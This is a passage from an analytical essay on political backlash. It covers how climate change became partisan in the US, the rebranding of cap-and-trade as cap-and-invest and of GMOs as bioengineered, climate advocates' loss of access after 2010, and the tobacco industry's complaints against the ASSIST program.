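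Accounts differ on which politicians did the damage. Skocpol blames conservatives. In February 2007 a United Nations panel called the evidence for warming "unequivocal", and Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* won two Academy Awards. Fox News switched from reporting the science to mocking it that same month, according to a study by the political scientist Frederick Mayer that Skocpol relies on. Fox ran 39 stories on climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007. Public concern had been rising among both Republicans and Democrats, but it peaked in 2007 and then fell. Skepticism grew much faster among Republicans than among Democrats.

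Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, attribute more of Republicans' climate skepticism to messages from Democratic politicians. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014, and used software to count each party's messages in climate news coverage. Republican skepticism tended to rise after Democratic politicians appeared in that coverage. In a follow-up experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more skeptical of it.

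In *Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute account of this work for general readers, Merkley and Stecula explain why Democrats' messages might matter more. At times Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of news stories about climate change, and they nearly always favored action. Republican politicians appeared less and less, eventually in under a tenth of stories, and their message was mixed. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than 20% of their statements cast doubt on the science. Gore was very prominent in 2007, and three quarters of Republicans disliked him.

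The experiment is the strongest evidence here because it shows that a Democratic endorsement alone can put Republicans off. However, it measured only an immediate reaction, and its participants, who were paid to take online surveys, are not typical voters. The news counts are harder to interpret. Gore appeared in more than half of Fox's climate stories in 2007, and by Skocpol's account Fox was ridiculing him at the time. Counting his appearances cannot separate the effect of what he said from the effect of what Fox's presenters said about him. Merkley and Stecula's results and Skocpol's may partly reflect the same broadcasts.

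They agree that the split began well before the 2009 bill. Merkley and Stecula trace it to the debate over the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, before which Republican and Democratic voters hardly differed. This existing trend is a good reason not to blame the cap-and-trade bill for most of the gap, but the trend may itself have been a reaction to the movement's earlier campaigns. Several fights over 30 years could each have widened the gap a little without any one of them looking decisive.

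If voters take their opinions from politicians, those opinions could also change back quickly once the politicians change theirs. Other ways of persuading Republicans have had little success. Dunlap and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies of messages that present climate action as good for the economy or national security, and found modest effects at best. In the one study that also showed people a message denying climate change, as the media often do, the favorable messages had no effect. Heat waves and floods did not reliably change minds either. How long the split lasts therefore depends heavily on what Republican politicians have to gain or lose by ending it.

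### Why Republican politicians did not come back

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores every member of Congress from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way. Skocpol averaged the scores for each party. The Democratic average was 29 points higher than the Republican average in 1990, 63.5 points higher in 2000, and 73.5 points higher in 2010. More than three quarters of the increase in the gap had happened by 2000, when few people had heard of cap-and-trade for carbon.

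Republican politicians moved much further and earlier than their voters. Skocpol points to conservative foundations and think tanks, which around 1990 began publishing many books disputing environmental science, and to wealthy groups that opposed taxes and regulation of any kind. Republicans who expected to lose a primary if they compromised had little reason to care that their constituents still wanted more spending on the environment.

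The scores are a poor guide to what happened after 2010, because they had almost no room left to fall. Republicans in the mid-2000s were already voting against the League close to 90% of the time. A politician who always votes no can still become more hostile, for example by denying that there is a problem or by promising never to vote yes. A few did exactly that:

- Mitt Romney had been open to cap-and-trade as governor of Massachusetts. He turned against it while running for president in 2008, and before winning the nomination in 2012 he began to question whether humans were warming the planet.
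- Fred Upton, a Michigan congressman with a moderate record on the environment, wanted to chair the House committee on energy. After the 2010 election he disowned his earlier statements that climate change was a serious problem, and joined a lawsuit to stop the federal government from regulating greenhouse gases.
- Nineteen of the 20 serious Republican challengers for Senate seats in 2010 said that climate science was inconclusive or wrong.

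Many of the new House Republicans had also signed pledges to oppose cap-and-trade. A pledge makes a position last longer because the next primary opponent can advertise that a legislator broke it. By the end of 2011, according to Skocpol, reporters in Washington could hardly find a Republican legislator willing to acknowledge global warming as an issue.

Some of this change began before the fight. Romney and McCain both changed position in 2007 or 2008, under pressure from Republican primary voters. The change also extended beyond climate, since every Senate Republican voted against health reform too. Without the cap-and-trade bill, Republicans would probably still have come to oppose Democratic climate policy almost unanimously, perhaps a few years later. The fight itself may have turned a general suspicion of environmentalists into a specific test that candidates had to pass.

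That test has lasted because politicians and voters hold each other to it. Republican leaders tell their voters that climate change is a Democratic cause, and the most committed of those voters then use primaries to punish leaders who treat it as anything else. In 2016, according to Dunlap and colleagues, only 30% of conservative Republicans thought that warming had begun, compared with 41% of all Republicans. A Republican politician who wanted to change the party's view would first face the voters who are hardest to persuade, in the primary.

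Younger Republicans may eventually weaken the test. Kennedy and Pula found that 48% of Republicans under 30 think the federal government does too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. In 2026, 54% of all Republicans still supported taking part in international climate efforts. But young people vote less in primaries, and some of them may adopt their party's view as they get older. If the test weakens only as one generation of primary voters replaces another, this cost will take decades to fade.

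### What one party could do alone

Party sorting had also made the Democrats more united. Forty-four House Democrats voted against cap-and-trade in 2009, but none voted against the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022. The act offered hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy, mostly as tax credits. No Republican in either chamber voted for it, and the evenly split Senate passed it 51–50 with the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

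Democrats became more united partly because views within the party changed and partly because it lost seats. Republicans now represented many of the coal and farming districts whose Democrats had resisted cap-and-trade. The remaining Democrats had voters who cared more about the climate, and after years without a major law their leaders were willing to spend political capital on one. They stopped looking for Republican partners and concentrated on winning every Democratic vote. The last holdout was Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who had fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a 2010 campaign advertisement. He voted yes after winning concessions for fossil fuels.

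The partisan strategy produced the largest climate law in American history after the bipartisan one had produced none, which is a serious objection to treating party identity as a pure loss for a movement. Depending on a single party still limited what the law could contain and left it only as secure as the Democrats' hold on Washington. To avoid needing 60 votes in the Senate, Democrats used budget reconciliation, a procedure reserved for taxes and spending. It allowed them to subsidize clean energy, but a legal limit on emissions would have been very hard to fit within it.

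That hold ended with the 2024 election. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure, without any Democratic votes, to repeal much of the 2022 law. They ended the tax credits for electric car buyers that September and gave wind and solar projects early deadlines to qualify for theirs. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries survived longer. Large parts of the law thus lasted only three years, while the referendum measures that Freitas-Groff studied lasted much longer on average. This may be because voters soon forgot those measures, whereas climate policy gets fresh attention every time a different party takes power.

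The executive branch's policy has shifted even further. Kennedy and Pula report that the Trump administration has withdrawn from international climate agreements and weakened power plant emission limits and car fuel-efficiency standards. The United States formally left the Paris climate agreement for the second time in January 2026. In March, only 31% of Republicans told Pew that the federal government was doing too little about climate change, so the administration faced little pressure from its own voters to stop.

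Apart from the policy lost in the repeal, the backlash means that climate advocates can now expect major federal legislation only when Democrats control the House, the Senate and the presidency. Democrats have controlled all three for two of the 15 years since the start of 2011.

### Why smoking and GM food did not split the parties

In 2009, two weeks before the House voted on cap-and-trade, Congress passed a law on federal regulation of tobacco, by 79–17 in the Senate and 307–97 in the House. At least 20 Republican senators must have voted for it. Like the climate bill, it was a large extension of federal regulation, and Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who wrote it, also co-wrote the climate bill.

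GM food did not divide Congress by party either. In 2016 a Republican Congress passed a national GM labeling law, 63–30 in the Senate and 306–117 in the House, with many votes from both parties, and Obama signed it. These votes are direct evidence only about politicians, but if voters take their cues from politicians, they have little reason to split over an issue on which party leaders cooperate.

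These cases make some explanations of the climate split less likely. Dislike of regulation cannot be enough on its own, since many conservatives voted to regulate tobacco. Business support does not explain the difference, because some large companies backed the climate bill and it became a party fight anyway. Scientific disagreement in the news does not explain it either, because such disagreement was more common in stories about GM food, which did not become a test of party loyalty as climate change did. Merkley and Stecula report in their essay that, among stories that featured experts, another expert disputed the science in 17% of those about climate and roughly 40% of those about GM food.

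Timing may help explain why smoking became less partisan than climate policy. The health campaign against smoking began in the 1960s, when the parties overlapped on many more subjects. Merkley and Stecula suggest that politicians have the most influence on new and complicated issues, and by 2009 most Americans had long since made up their minds about smoking. Timing cannot explain why GM food also became less partisan, because it reached the market in the mid-1990s, at about the time the parties began to divide over the climate.

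GM food probably avoided a partisan split mainly because neither party adopted the cause. No one as prominent and partisan as Gore became its public face, and opponents of GM food included both left-wing environmentalists and people who distrust government and big companies alike. Carbon limits also threatened industries that many Republican states depended on, and they implied a much larger role for government in the economy than a food label does.

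Merkley and Stecula warn that legislation about GM labels could make the subject partisan. The 2016 law suggests that a fight in Congress is not enough to cause this. Senators argued bitterly over the labels, but they disagreed within their parties as well as between them, so a voter who looked to party leaders would not have found a clear answer.

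## Stigmatized vocabulary: "cap-and-trade" and "GMO"

The 2016 federal law on GM labels required companies to describe GM food as "bioengineered", a word that few shoppers knew. In 2025 California's legislature voted to rename the state's cap-and-trade program "cap-and-invest". Both changes look like attempts to avoid a term that a long political fight had stigmatized. It is less clear how much harm the old terms were doing, but in California it was probably not much.

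### Three reasons to avoid a word

A word can become toxic even though people would still accept the policy it names. The policy can then survive under another name.

A word can also stigmatize everything it names, including things that had no part in the original dispute. For example, a harmless "restructuring" can frighten staff who remember an earlier one.

Sometimes the idea itself is unpopular, and its supporters avoid the usual word for it because people understand exactly what it means. A council that renames its parking charge an "access contribution" will gain little, since drivers still have to pay.

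The simplest way to tell whether people dislike a policy or its name is to describe the same policy to two randomly chosen groups, using a different name for each. If support is equally low in both groups, people dislike the policy itself and a new name will not help. If support is higher under the new name, the old name was probably reducing it. Researchers can then apply the old name to something new to see whether it lowers support for that too.

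Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010), in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, tested the word "tax" in this way. They had about 900 Americans choose between otherwise identical products, one of which cost more because it included a charge for carbon emissions. Republicans and independents were less willing to pay the charge when the researchers called it a tax instead of an offset. Democrats' choices did not depend on the name.

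A new name can also score well only because people do not recognize what it refers to, and that advantage may vanish once an opponent explains it. A good test therefore gives both groups a full description of the policy, but few of the available studies do this.

### From "cap-and-trade" to "cap-and-invest"

Cap-and-trade was once a Republican idea. In 1990 President George H.W. Bush supported a law to halve emissions of sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Power plants that could cut emissions cheaply were allowed to sell their spare permits to others. This appealed to Republicans as business-friendly, according to *The inside story of how 'cap and trade' became 'cap and invest'* (Mulkern, 2024). Twenty years later some Republicans attacked the national climate bill as "cap and tax". The phrase worked partly because it had some truth in it, since companies that have to buy permits pass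 much of the cost on to customers.

The replacement for "cap-and-trade" came from Reuven Carlyle, a Democratic state senator in Washington, where voters had twice rejected a charge on carbon. In 2019 Carlyle read that some Californians wanted their state's permit revenue "invested" in local projects, and he proposed a similar program called "cap and invest". The governor signed it into law in May 2021, and the market raised $1.8 billion in 2023, its first year. Brian Heywood, a wealthy Republican donor, then sponsored a ballot measure to repeal it. Voters rejected the repeal in November 2024 by about 62% to 38%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washingtonians vote to keep ‘cap-and-invest’ carbon reduction program* (2024).

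Much more than the policy's name had changed by 2024, so the new name may not explain why it survived. The measure that Washington's voters rejected in 2018 had already avoided the word "tax" by calling its charge a fee. It promised to spend the money on clean energy, forests and clean water, and about 57% of voters still said no. By 2024 the state was already spending the money, so voters had something to lose. The oil industry also spent about $30 million against the 2018 measure but largely stayed out of the 2024 campaign.

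In the National Caucus of Environmental Legislators' *What We Can Learn from Washington's Cap & Invest Program* (2025), the winning campaigners credit a coalition that included firefighters, nurses and Amazon, popular projects such as wildfire prevention, free transit for young people and salmon habitat, and their choice of words. They say that the name "matters immensely" and that they avoided the word "tax". They had no way to separate the effects of these factors, and campaigners who have just won tend to judge their slogans favorably.

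Other results from the same election suggest that the name mattered less than they think. Ballotpedia's *Washington 2024 ballot measures* shows that voters also refused, by 64% to 36%, to repeal a tax on capital gains, although everyone called it a tax. Only people with gains of more than $250,000 had to pay it. Voters also approved, by 52% to 48%, a measure to stop governments from restricting access to natural gas, so they were not simply backing every green policy. Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 2117* shows that the repeal measure's own title combined "carbon tax credit trading" with "cap-and-invest". The law's opponents therefore lost even though they had got the word "tax" in front of voters.

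California offers a stronger reason for doubt, because its carbon market survived for 13 years under the supposedly toxic name "cap-and-trade". The market began in 2012, and the legislature extended it under that name in 2017. In 2023 it brought in more than $3 billion. Mary Nichols, who ran the agency in charge of the market when it began, told Mulkern (2025) that this money had become "a major part" of its political support. Mulkern's article, *The guy behind ‘cap and invest’ talks about Newsom using his slogan*, also reports that Governor Gavin Newsom announced the new name only in May 2025. That September the legislature extended the program through 2045 and declared its intent to rename it, while keeping most of its features (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2025).

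Revenue therefore better explains why the policy survived in both states. The name may have helped by advertising the revenue, because "invest", unlike "trade", suggests that voters will get something. In Pennsylvania, where Governor Josh Shapiro proposed a cap-and-invest plan, the state senate's Republican majority leader called it "cap and tax". The old attack worked equally well on the new name because it was about the cost, which had not changed.

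### Whether Democrats should say "climate"

Some advisers went further and told campaigners to avoid the subject of climate change altogether. Mother Jones' *The First Rule of Fighting Climate Change* reports that the Republican pollster Frank Luntz gave this advice to supporters of the national bill while they were still trying to pass it. After 2010, consultants recommended "green jobs" as one of the safer topics.

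That recommendation has not held up well. The Potential Energy Coalition, which produces climate advertising, tested 11 messages on about 41,000 people in six countries, including a control group that saw no message. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026), which paid for the study, reports that messages about the consequences of warming raised support about twice as much as messages about jobs and innovation. In the United States, a message about the direct effects of overheating raised support by nine points, while one about energy innovation had no significant effect. "Green jobs" had also been among the weakest topics in the coalition's earlier tests over six years.

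The study compared whole messages, so it cannot show whether any particular word did harm. Its sponsors also want people to keep talking about climate change. Jobs may have been a better subject in 2010, when almost one in ten American workers was unemployed.

Democrats did not stay quiet about climate change for long. According to Fortune (2026), they talked about it constantly during Trump's first term, especially in the 2020 primaries. Any stigma the cap-and-trade fight had left on the word "climate" was no longer enough to deter them ten years later.

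Democrats went quiet about climate change again after losing the 2024 election. Mentions of it in congressional Democrats' press releases have fallen 80% since 2021, according to a count cited in CleanTechnica's *After A Long, Hot Summer, “Climate-Hushing” Is Missing The Moment* (2026). Tom Steyer made climate change central to his 2020 presidential campaign but did not mention it in the advertisement that launched his 2025 campaign for governor of California.

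In September 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, advised the party not to say "climate change." Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?* reports that the advice was based on findings that voters in contested states agreed climate change was a problem but gave it low priority, and that people strongly associated the words "climate" and "climate change" with Democrats. A different term might weaken the partisan association, but it would not make anyone care more about the problem.

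In the summer of 2026, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara tested whether the word "climate" puts people off a policy, in two surveys of about 3,500 people in total. Respondents read about a government program to invest in solar and wind energy, with its goal described as addressing climate change, developing new energy sources or reducing air pollution. KNSI's *‘Climate hushing’ has swept the Democratic Party* reports that about two thirds of respondents, and about 60% of Republicans, supported the program whichever goal they read.

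The researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates with randomly assigned priorities. Making climate change a top priority raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 4.5 percentage points. It made no difference among people open to voting Republican, but it hurt candidates among committed Republicans, which fits the party sorting described earlier.

By this test, "climate" is not a toxic word for most voters, and the policy it described is popular, so none of the three explanations fits Democrats' silence well. Respondents ranked climate change 12th out of 15 issues, so more likely, politicians would rather talk about something voters care about more. Tré Easton of Searchlight makes this argument, saying that if mentioning climate change brings only a small benefit, a candidate should look for the subject that brings the biggest one.

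Survey respondents didn't hear opponents call the program a waste of money or a threat to petrol cars, and the questions were about subsidies, which are easier to like than limits. Liam Kerr, whose group WelcomePAC supports centrist Democrats, points instead to candidates who won in places that voted for Trump. Jared Golden of Maine, for example, won a House seat in 2024 after boasting of opposing Biden's electric car rules. But Golden had also taken a different position on policy, so his victory is little evidence of the word's effect.

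The two sides also disagree about the consequences of silence. Matto Mildenberger, who worked on the surveys, thinks Democrats will not pass another climate law unless they have spent the preceding years arguing for one, as they did before 2022. Easton replies that a policy lasts longer if voters do not see it as one party's pet project. The repeal of much of the 2022 law supports Easton's point, but Democrats probably could not have passed such a large law without drawing attention to it.

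### How "GMO" became a warning

From October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crops for more than five years. No law ordered this de facto moratorium. Several governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM ingredients. It did so in 2003 and approved a GM sweet corn in 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules.

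The complaint did little to help GM food in Europe. Food with more than a trace of GM ingredients now had to carry a label saying so, and most supermarkets and food companies changed their ingredients to avoid the label. Few European shoppers ever had the chance to buy a labeled product and find that it did them no harm.

American companies wanted to prevent the same thing at home. In 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on GM food. Early polls showed it far ahead. Seed and food companies then helped finance an opposition campaign that warned of higher grocery bills. The campaign spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as the measure's supporters. The measure lost 51% to 49%.

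Campaigners turned to state legislatures. Connecticut and Maine passed labeling laws that would take effect only if enough other states followed. Vermont's law had no such condition, and in July 2016 it became the first to take effect. Companies that sold food nationwide did not want a different label for each state. At the end of that month, Obama signed the federal law, which gave campaigners nationwide labels but preempted state ones, so they lost control of the labels' content.

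The Department of Agriculture later asked the public about four possible labels, none of which contained the word "genetic". Many people asked instead for "GMO" or "genetic engineering", which they thought shoppers would understand. The department kept "bioengineered", the term Congress had used. Howell, Newcomb and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods*, suspect that officials wanted to avoid words that opponents had turned into insults, although the department never said so.

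### Did labels frighten people?

Companies had feared that shoppers would treat a compulsory label as a warning. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, tested this in Vermont by combining Jane Kolodinsky's surveys in the state with Jayson Lusk's monthly national ones. They compared how opinion changed in Vermont after the labels appeared with how it changed in the country as a whole. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, is meant to remove the effect of anything that moved opinion everywhere, such as a television report on GM crops.

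The labels reduced opposition to GM food by an estimated 19%. According to the Alliance for Science's *Labeling decreases opposition toward GMOs, study finds* (2018), the data covered more than 7,800 people between 2014 and 2017, and opposition fell in Vermont while it kept rising nationally. Lusk had worried that labels would put people off, but concluded that the worry was probably misplaced.

The result is encouraging for labels but not conclusive. Purdue University's *Ag economists* explains that the Vermont surveys asked how strongly people opposed GM food, while the national ones asked how concerned they were about it. Anything that made people more concerned without making them more opposed would have looked like an effect of the labels. Vermont was also a single state with an unusually strong campaign against GM food. Some residents may have become less opposed because their side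 had won, whether or not they read a label.

The Vermont labels said "produced with genetic engineering" or similar wording, so the study did not test the term "GMO". It does show that opposition can fall while a supposedly alarming phrase appears on food in every supermarket. Experience with labeled food may have reassured people, or they may have trusted companies more once the companies stopped hiding the information.

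### Changing only the words on the label

Howell and colleagues came closer to testing vocabulary alone. They asked 1,325 American adults to imagine a food they regularly bought, with one of seven statements on the label. Each statement was randomly assigned to about 189 people. Four used official terms, such as "Bioengineered" and "Produced with genetic modification", and two used invented terms, "Bio-designed" and "Genetically designed". The seventh, "Not produced with GMOs", was included for comparison.

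People liked the food best when it was described as "Not produced with GMOs". Of the other six terms, only "Bio-designed" scored above the midpoint of the scale, and only slightly. It did significantly better than the other five, except "Bioengineered". "Genetically designed" did badly even though it also refers to design, which suggests that "genetic" puts people off.

The effect extended to qualities unrelated to genes. Participants rated how the label would affect fair trade, which the researchers defined as paying fair prices to producers in developing countries. The scale ran from 1 (greatly decrease) to 5 (greatly increase), with 3 as neutral.

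| Words on the label | Average score for fair trade |
|---|---|
| Not produced with GMOs | 3.5 |
| Bio-designed | 3.0 |
| Bioengineered | 2.9 |
| Genetically designed | 2.6 |

The word "genetically" gives no information about whether a farmer in Kenya got a fair price, so people seem to have formed a general dislike of the food and let it shape every answer. This is good evidence that genetic terms stigmatize whatever they describe.

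The first experiment is weaker evidence that a new name would remove the stigma, because the researchers did not define any of the terms. Some people may have liked "Bio-designed" food only because they did not realize it was GM. A second experiment, with 606 people, tested nine more labels. "Designed" scored significantly better than "Derived from bioengineering", but people's overall attitude to the food was below the midpoint under all nine. Howell and colleagues concluded that even the best wording could not overcome people's existing distrust.

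Surveys may also overstate how much people avoid GM food when they shop. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, students' reported choices did not depend on whether a label said a food contained GMOs, even among students who noticed the label and believed GMOs were dangerous. The stigma may therefore do more damage through supermarkets and food companies, which avoid the ingredients in advance, than through shoppers.

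Businesses also have a reason to maintain the stigma. They can charge more for products with a "non-GMO" seal, and the 2016 law lets them advertise organic food as "non-GMO". American supermarket shoppers are thus likely to see the old term, "GMO", mostly as something that good food does not contain. This helps to explain why the term is still stigmatized almost three decades after the EU stopped approving GM crops.

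### A separate name for gene editing

In Europe, the stigma attached to "GMO" also spread through the law. EU rules define GM organisms by the method used to make them, and the 2018 court ruling put gene-edited plants in the same category as older GM crops. A plant with one small change that could have arisen through ordinary breeding needed the same approval and label as one with a bacterial gene.

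The 2026 regulation uses a different term, "new genomic techniques", and divides the plants into two groups. Plants with only a few changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional. Plants with more extensive changes will stay under the existing GM rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The first GM crops became notorious for tolerating weedkillers or producing their own insecticide. At Parliament's request, plants with either trait cannot join the conventional group, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

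Supporters of gene editing thus had to change much more than a name. They won easier rules for some plants by separating them, legally and biologically, from the crops that people had objected to. The more heavily edited plants also received the new name but did not get the easier rules. The regulation applies from July 2028, and until then every gene-edited plant falls under the old rules.

Opponents have rejected the new term. On the day of the vote, EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement that Parliament had failed to protect farmers and consumers from "new GMOs". Belaud (2026) objected to that label in *Le Parlement européen valide les nouvelles techniques génomiques*, arguing that these plants contain no foreign genes. It is too early to know which name the European public will adopt, since few people have seen the products.

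### What a new name costs

A movement that changes its vocabulary loses the recognition its old words had. In Howell and colleagues' second experiment, people rated "Derived from bioengineering" 3.4 out of 5 for ease of understanding, but rated "Derived from design", which they liked better, only 2.6. People may like the most attractive names partly because they learn so little from them.

The old name may also stay in use. Axios' *Inslee fights repeal of his signature cap-and-trade law* used the term that Washington State's government had spent five years trying to replace. Supporters then have to explain that the two names mean the same thing, even though they wanted people to forget the connection.

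Renaming also invites accusations, sometimes from both sides, that the people behind it have something to hide. Heywood called "cap-and-invest" "putting lipstick on a pig." From the left, *Rebranding of California carbon market as ‘cap-and-invest’ is a cynical ploy* (Hughes, 2025) argued that the change was superficial because the program still centered on trading permits to pollute. The Center for Food Safety, which campaigns against GM crops, sued over the federal labels and said that "bioengineered" misled shoppers.

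These critics have a stronger case when only the name has changed. Carlyle can answer that Washington's program puts more emphasis on spending, and that investors hoping to resell permits bought less than 9% of those sold at an auction in May 2024. The Department of Agriculture could only promise to teach the public what its new word meant, and the surveys by Howell and colleagues, years later, suggest that people distrusted the food about as much as before.

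## Lost access: climate coalitions and tobacco control

Climate advocates have had almost no Republican partners for a national limit on carbon emissions since 2010. Tobacco control advocates faced years of legal complaints in the 1990s and then fell out among themselves, but by 2009 they had enough support in both parties to pass a major federal law. Their most lasting loss came from state laws that forbade cities to make their own tobacco rules. Many states had passed such laws, and most of them outlasted the fights that produced them.

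### Who stops listening, and why

A movement can have good access to one party but none to the other, to an agency but not to Congress, or to a city council but not to the state government. Access to companies matters too, partly because companies can often get a hearing from legislators who would not meet campaigners.

Officials sometimes withdraw access as punishment, which is a backlash cost. If a senator's office always returned a group's calls but stops after the group attacks the senator on television, the group probably lost its access because of the attack. If the senator instead loses an election to someone from a hostile party, the group's access lapses, as it would have even if the group had been polite. That lapse is a backlash cost only if the backlash helped decide the election.

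To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the same officials changed their behavior, and whether they avoid the group on every subject or only on the disputed one. Neither question matters much when a law has taken away the power the group wants an official to use. For example, a city council may be as friendly to the group as before but no longer have the power to ban smoking in restaurants.

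### A coalition built to borrow access

By 2007 environmental groups had little access to Republicans in Congress. The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) let them use the access that businesses had. It had 32 members by the end of 2008, according to *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013), a history of the campaign for climate legislation based on more than 75 interviews. Members included the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and some of the country's largest electric utilities, oil refiners, carmakers and chemical companies.

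The companies joined because they expected a climate law and wanted to help write it. They also hoped to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from regulating greenhouse gases on its own, as the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that it could. The environmental groups had seen earlier bills fail and wanted powerful allies. In the two years before Obama took office, electric utilities and oil and gas companies spent nearly $492 million on lobbying, while environmental groups spent about $35 million. Most of the environmental groups were charities, which may not spend money on election campaigns.

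In January 2009 the partnership published a detailed plan for a cap-and-trade law. The National Wildlife Federation left the partnership at about that time, but the other members helped get a bill through the House. They then needed votes from Republican senators, but the number available was already falling.

In June 2008, 48 senators, including seven Republicans, voted to advance an earlier cap-and-trade bill. By the time the Senate began work on its own bill in the fall of 2009, only two of the seven, Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe of Maine, were still in office. Three had lost their seats, one had retired and one had resigned. Democrats took four of the five seats, so the turnover probably gained votes for the bill, but it left advocates with fewer Republicans to negotiate with. None of these departures was punishment for supporting cap-and-trade, and most happened before the fight over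 the new bill began.

John McCain and Lindsey Graham stayed in the Senate but stopped negotiating on climate. They seem to have withdrawn because party sorting made it risky for a Republican to be seen helping to write a climate bill. Neither McCain's primary fight nor Graham's complaint about immigration suggests that they were retaliating against environmental groups.

BP, ConocoPhillips and the machinery maker Caterpillar also quit USCAP in February 2010. ConocoPhillips objected to the terms of the bills in Congress, which it said penalized American refineries and neglected natural gas. A company that had joined to shape a law also had less reason to stay once the law looked unlikely to pass. After the Senate gave up that July, USCAP had no bill to work for and faded away.

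Bartosiewicz and Miley fault the environmental groups for starting their Senate campaign too late and for underestimating the reaction to the House vote. They also describe a long-standing gap between the national organizations in Washington and the local groups that organize ordinary citizens. As a result, the national groups had little popular support to draw on when the companies' influence won few Republican votes.

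### Closed on carbon, open on chemicals

If Republicans had been punishing environmental groups, we would expect them to have shunned those groups on other subjects too. Skocpol made a similar prediction in 2013, but later events mostly contradict it.

In 2016 a Republican Congress rewrote the main federal law on toxic chemicals. The Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP, had spent years working on the compromise with chemical companies and senators from both parties. The House passed the bill 403 to 12.

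In December 2020, Donald Trump signed an even more surprising law, which cuts the production and import of hydrofluorocarbons by 85% over about 15 years. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and air conditioners, are powerful greenhouse gases. The EPA gives companies a shrinking number of allowances that they may trade, so the law is effectively a cap-and-trade program, though it isn't called one. A Republican senator from Louisiana and a Democrat from Delaware led the effort. American chemical makers supported it because they already sold substitutes.

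Republican legislators had therefore refused to cooperate on only one subject, carbon emissions from fossil fuels. They were still open to working with environmental groups, and even to the same policy method. USCAP's approach of relying on companies to win Republican support could still work if the companies expected to profit and few primary voters were paying attention, but neither was true of the 2009 bill.

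### Whether climate advocates lost access or exchanged it

After 2010 the climate movement put more of its effort into places where it did not need Republican senators, most importantly the EPA. The companies in USCAP had hoped a law would spare them from EPA regulation, but no law passed and the agency went ahead.

Good access to an agency did not guarantee results, even under a friendly president. In September 2011, with an election approaching, Obama shelved tighter smog standards that the EPA's scientists had recommended. The agency did limit mercury from power plants that December, and in 2015 it issued the Clean Power Plan, which set carbon limits for the electricity industry. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before it took effect. In 2022 it ruled that the EPA had no authority to make the industry shift from coal to other sources, as the plan would have done.

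Advocates' influence at the EPA has also depended on who is president. They lost it in 2017, regained it in 2021 and lost it again in 2025, when the agency moved to revoke its own 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. An election could reverse most of these losses, but not the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling, which limits what even a sympathetic EPA can do unless Congress changes the law or the Court overturns the ruling.

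States offered another route, though not all of this access was new, because several had been receptive before 2010. Access to states also depended on who won elections. New Jersey left a regional carbon market for power plants at the end of 2011 under a Republican governor and rejoined in 2020 under a Democrat.

The Sierra Club, which had stayed out of USCAP, campaigned against individual coal plants. It took its case to state utility commissions, permit hearings and courts, where a plant's costs and pollution mattered more than the views of primary voters. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about 45% in 2010 to 16% in 2023. Cheap natural gas was a major reason, so not all of the decline was due to the campaign, but the campaign gave the movement useful work while it lacked access to Congress.

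Climate advocates replaced only part of the access they lost. They found officials who would listen to them about power plants and state programs, but none of those officials could cap emissions across the whole economy. The change also made advocates more dependent on Democrats, since Democratic presidents and governors were usually the ones who gave them access.

### The complaints against ASSIST

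In October 1991 the federal government announced the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study, or ASSIST. The federal National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society, a charity, would spend about $140 million over seven years in 17 states. State health departments used the money to build local coalitions, which pressed for smoking bans, higher tobacco taxes and limits on advertising.

These coalitions alarmed the cigarette companies. *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, by White, Bero and colleagues, reconstructs the companies' response from about 1,350 internal documents that lawsuits later made public. The government announced the program on a Friday, and by Monday executives were circulating plans to obtain the program's records, get allies in Congress to protest, and stop the coalitions from using federal money to influence legislation. An executive of the Tobacco Institute,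 the companies' lobbying group, wrote in a speech prepared for a 1992 meeting that catching the coalitions lobbying "offers our best shot" at redirecting them. That August three senators complained to the health secretary in a letter that repeated whole sentences from a memo by the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds.

At the time, federal law barred the coalitions from using ASSIST money to lobby Congress, but it allowed them to lobby state and local governments. Health officials could also argue for a policy in general, as long as they were not promoting a particular bill. The industry called nearly all of this lobbying and filed complaints about it:

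- In Colorado, where campaigners wanted to raise the cigarette tax from 20 to 70 cents a pack, the industry and its allies brought five legal actions. State officials ultimately upheld only minor violations, such as mentioning the tax in a newsletter.
- In Washington State, the health department handed over more than 5,000 pages of records, which took 360 hours of staff time. A tobacconist then filed a 425-page complaint, with the Tobacco Institute paying the legal fees. The case ended in December 1999 with a $2,500 penalty for failing to report the funding of four programs.
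- In Minnesota, the state ethics board dismissed 15 of 16 complaints.
- Federal investigators reviewed eight activities and at first objected to one, a $1,470 advertisement about smoking in New Jersey casinos. Auditors later accepted that expense too.

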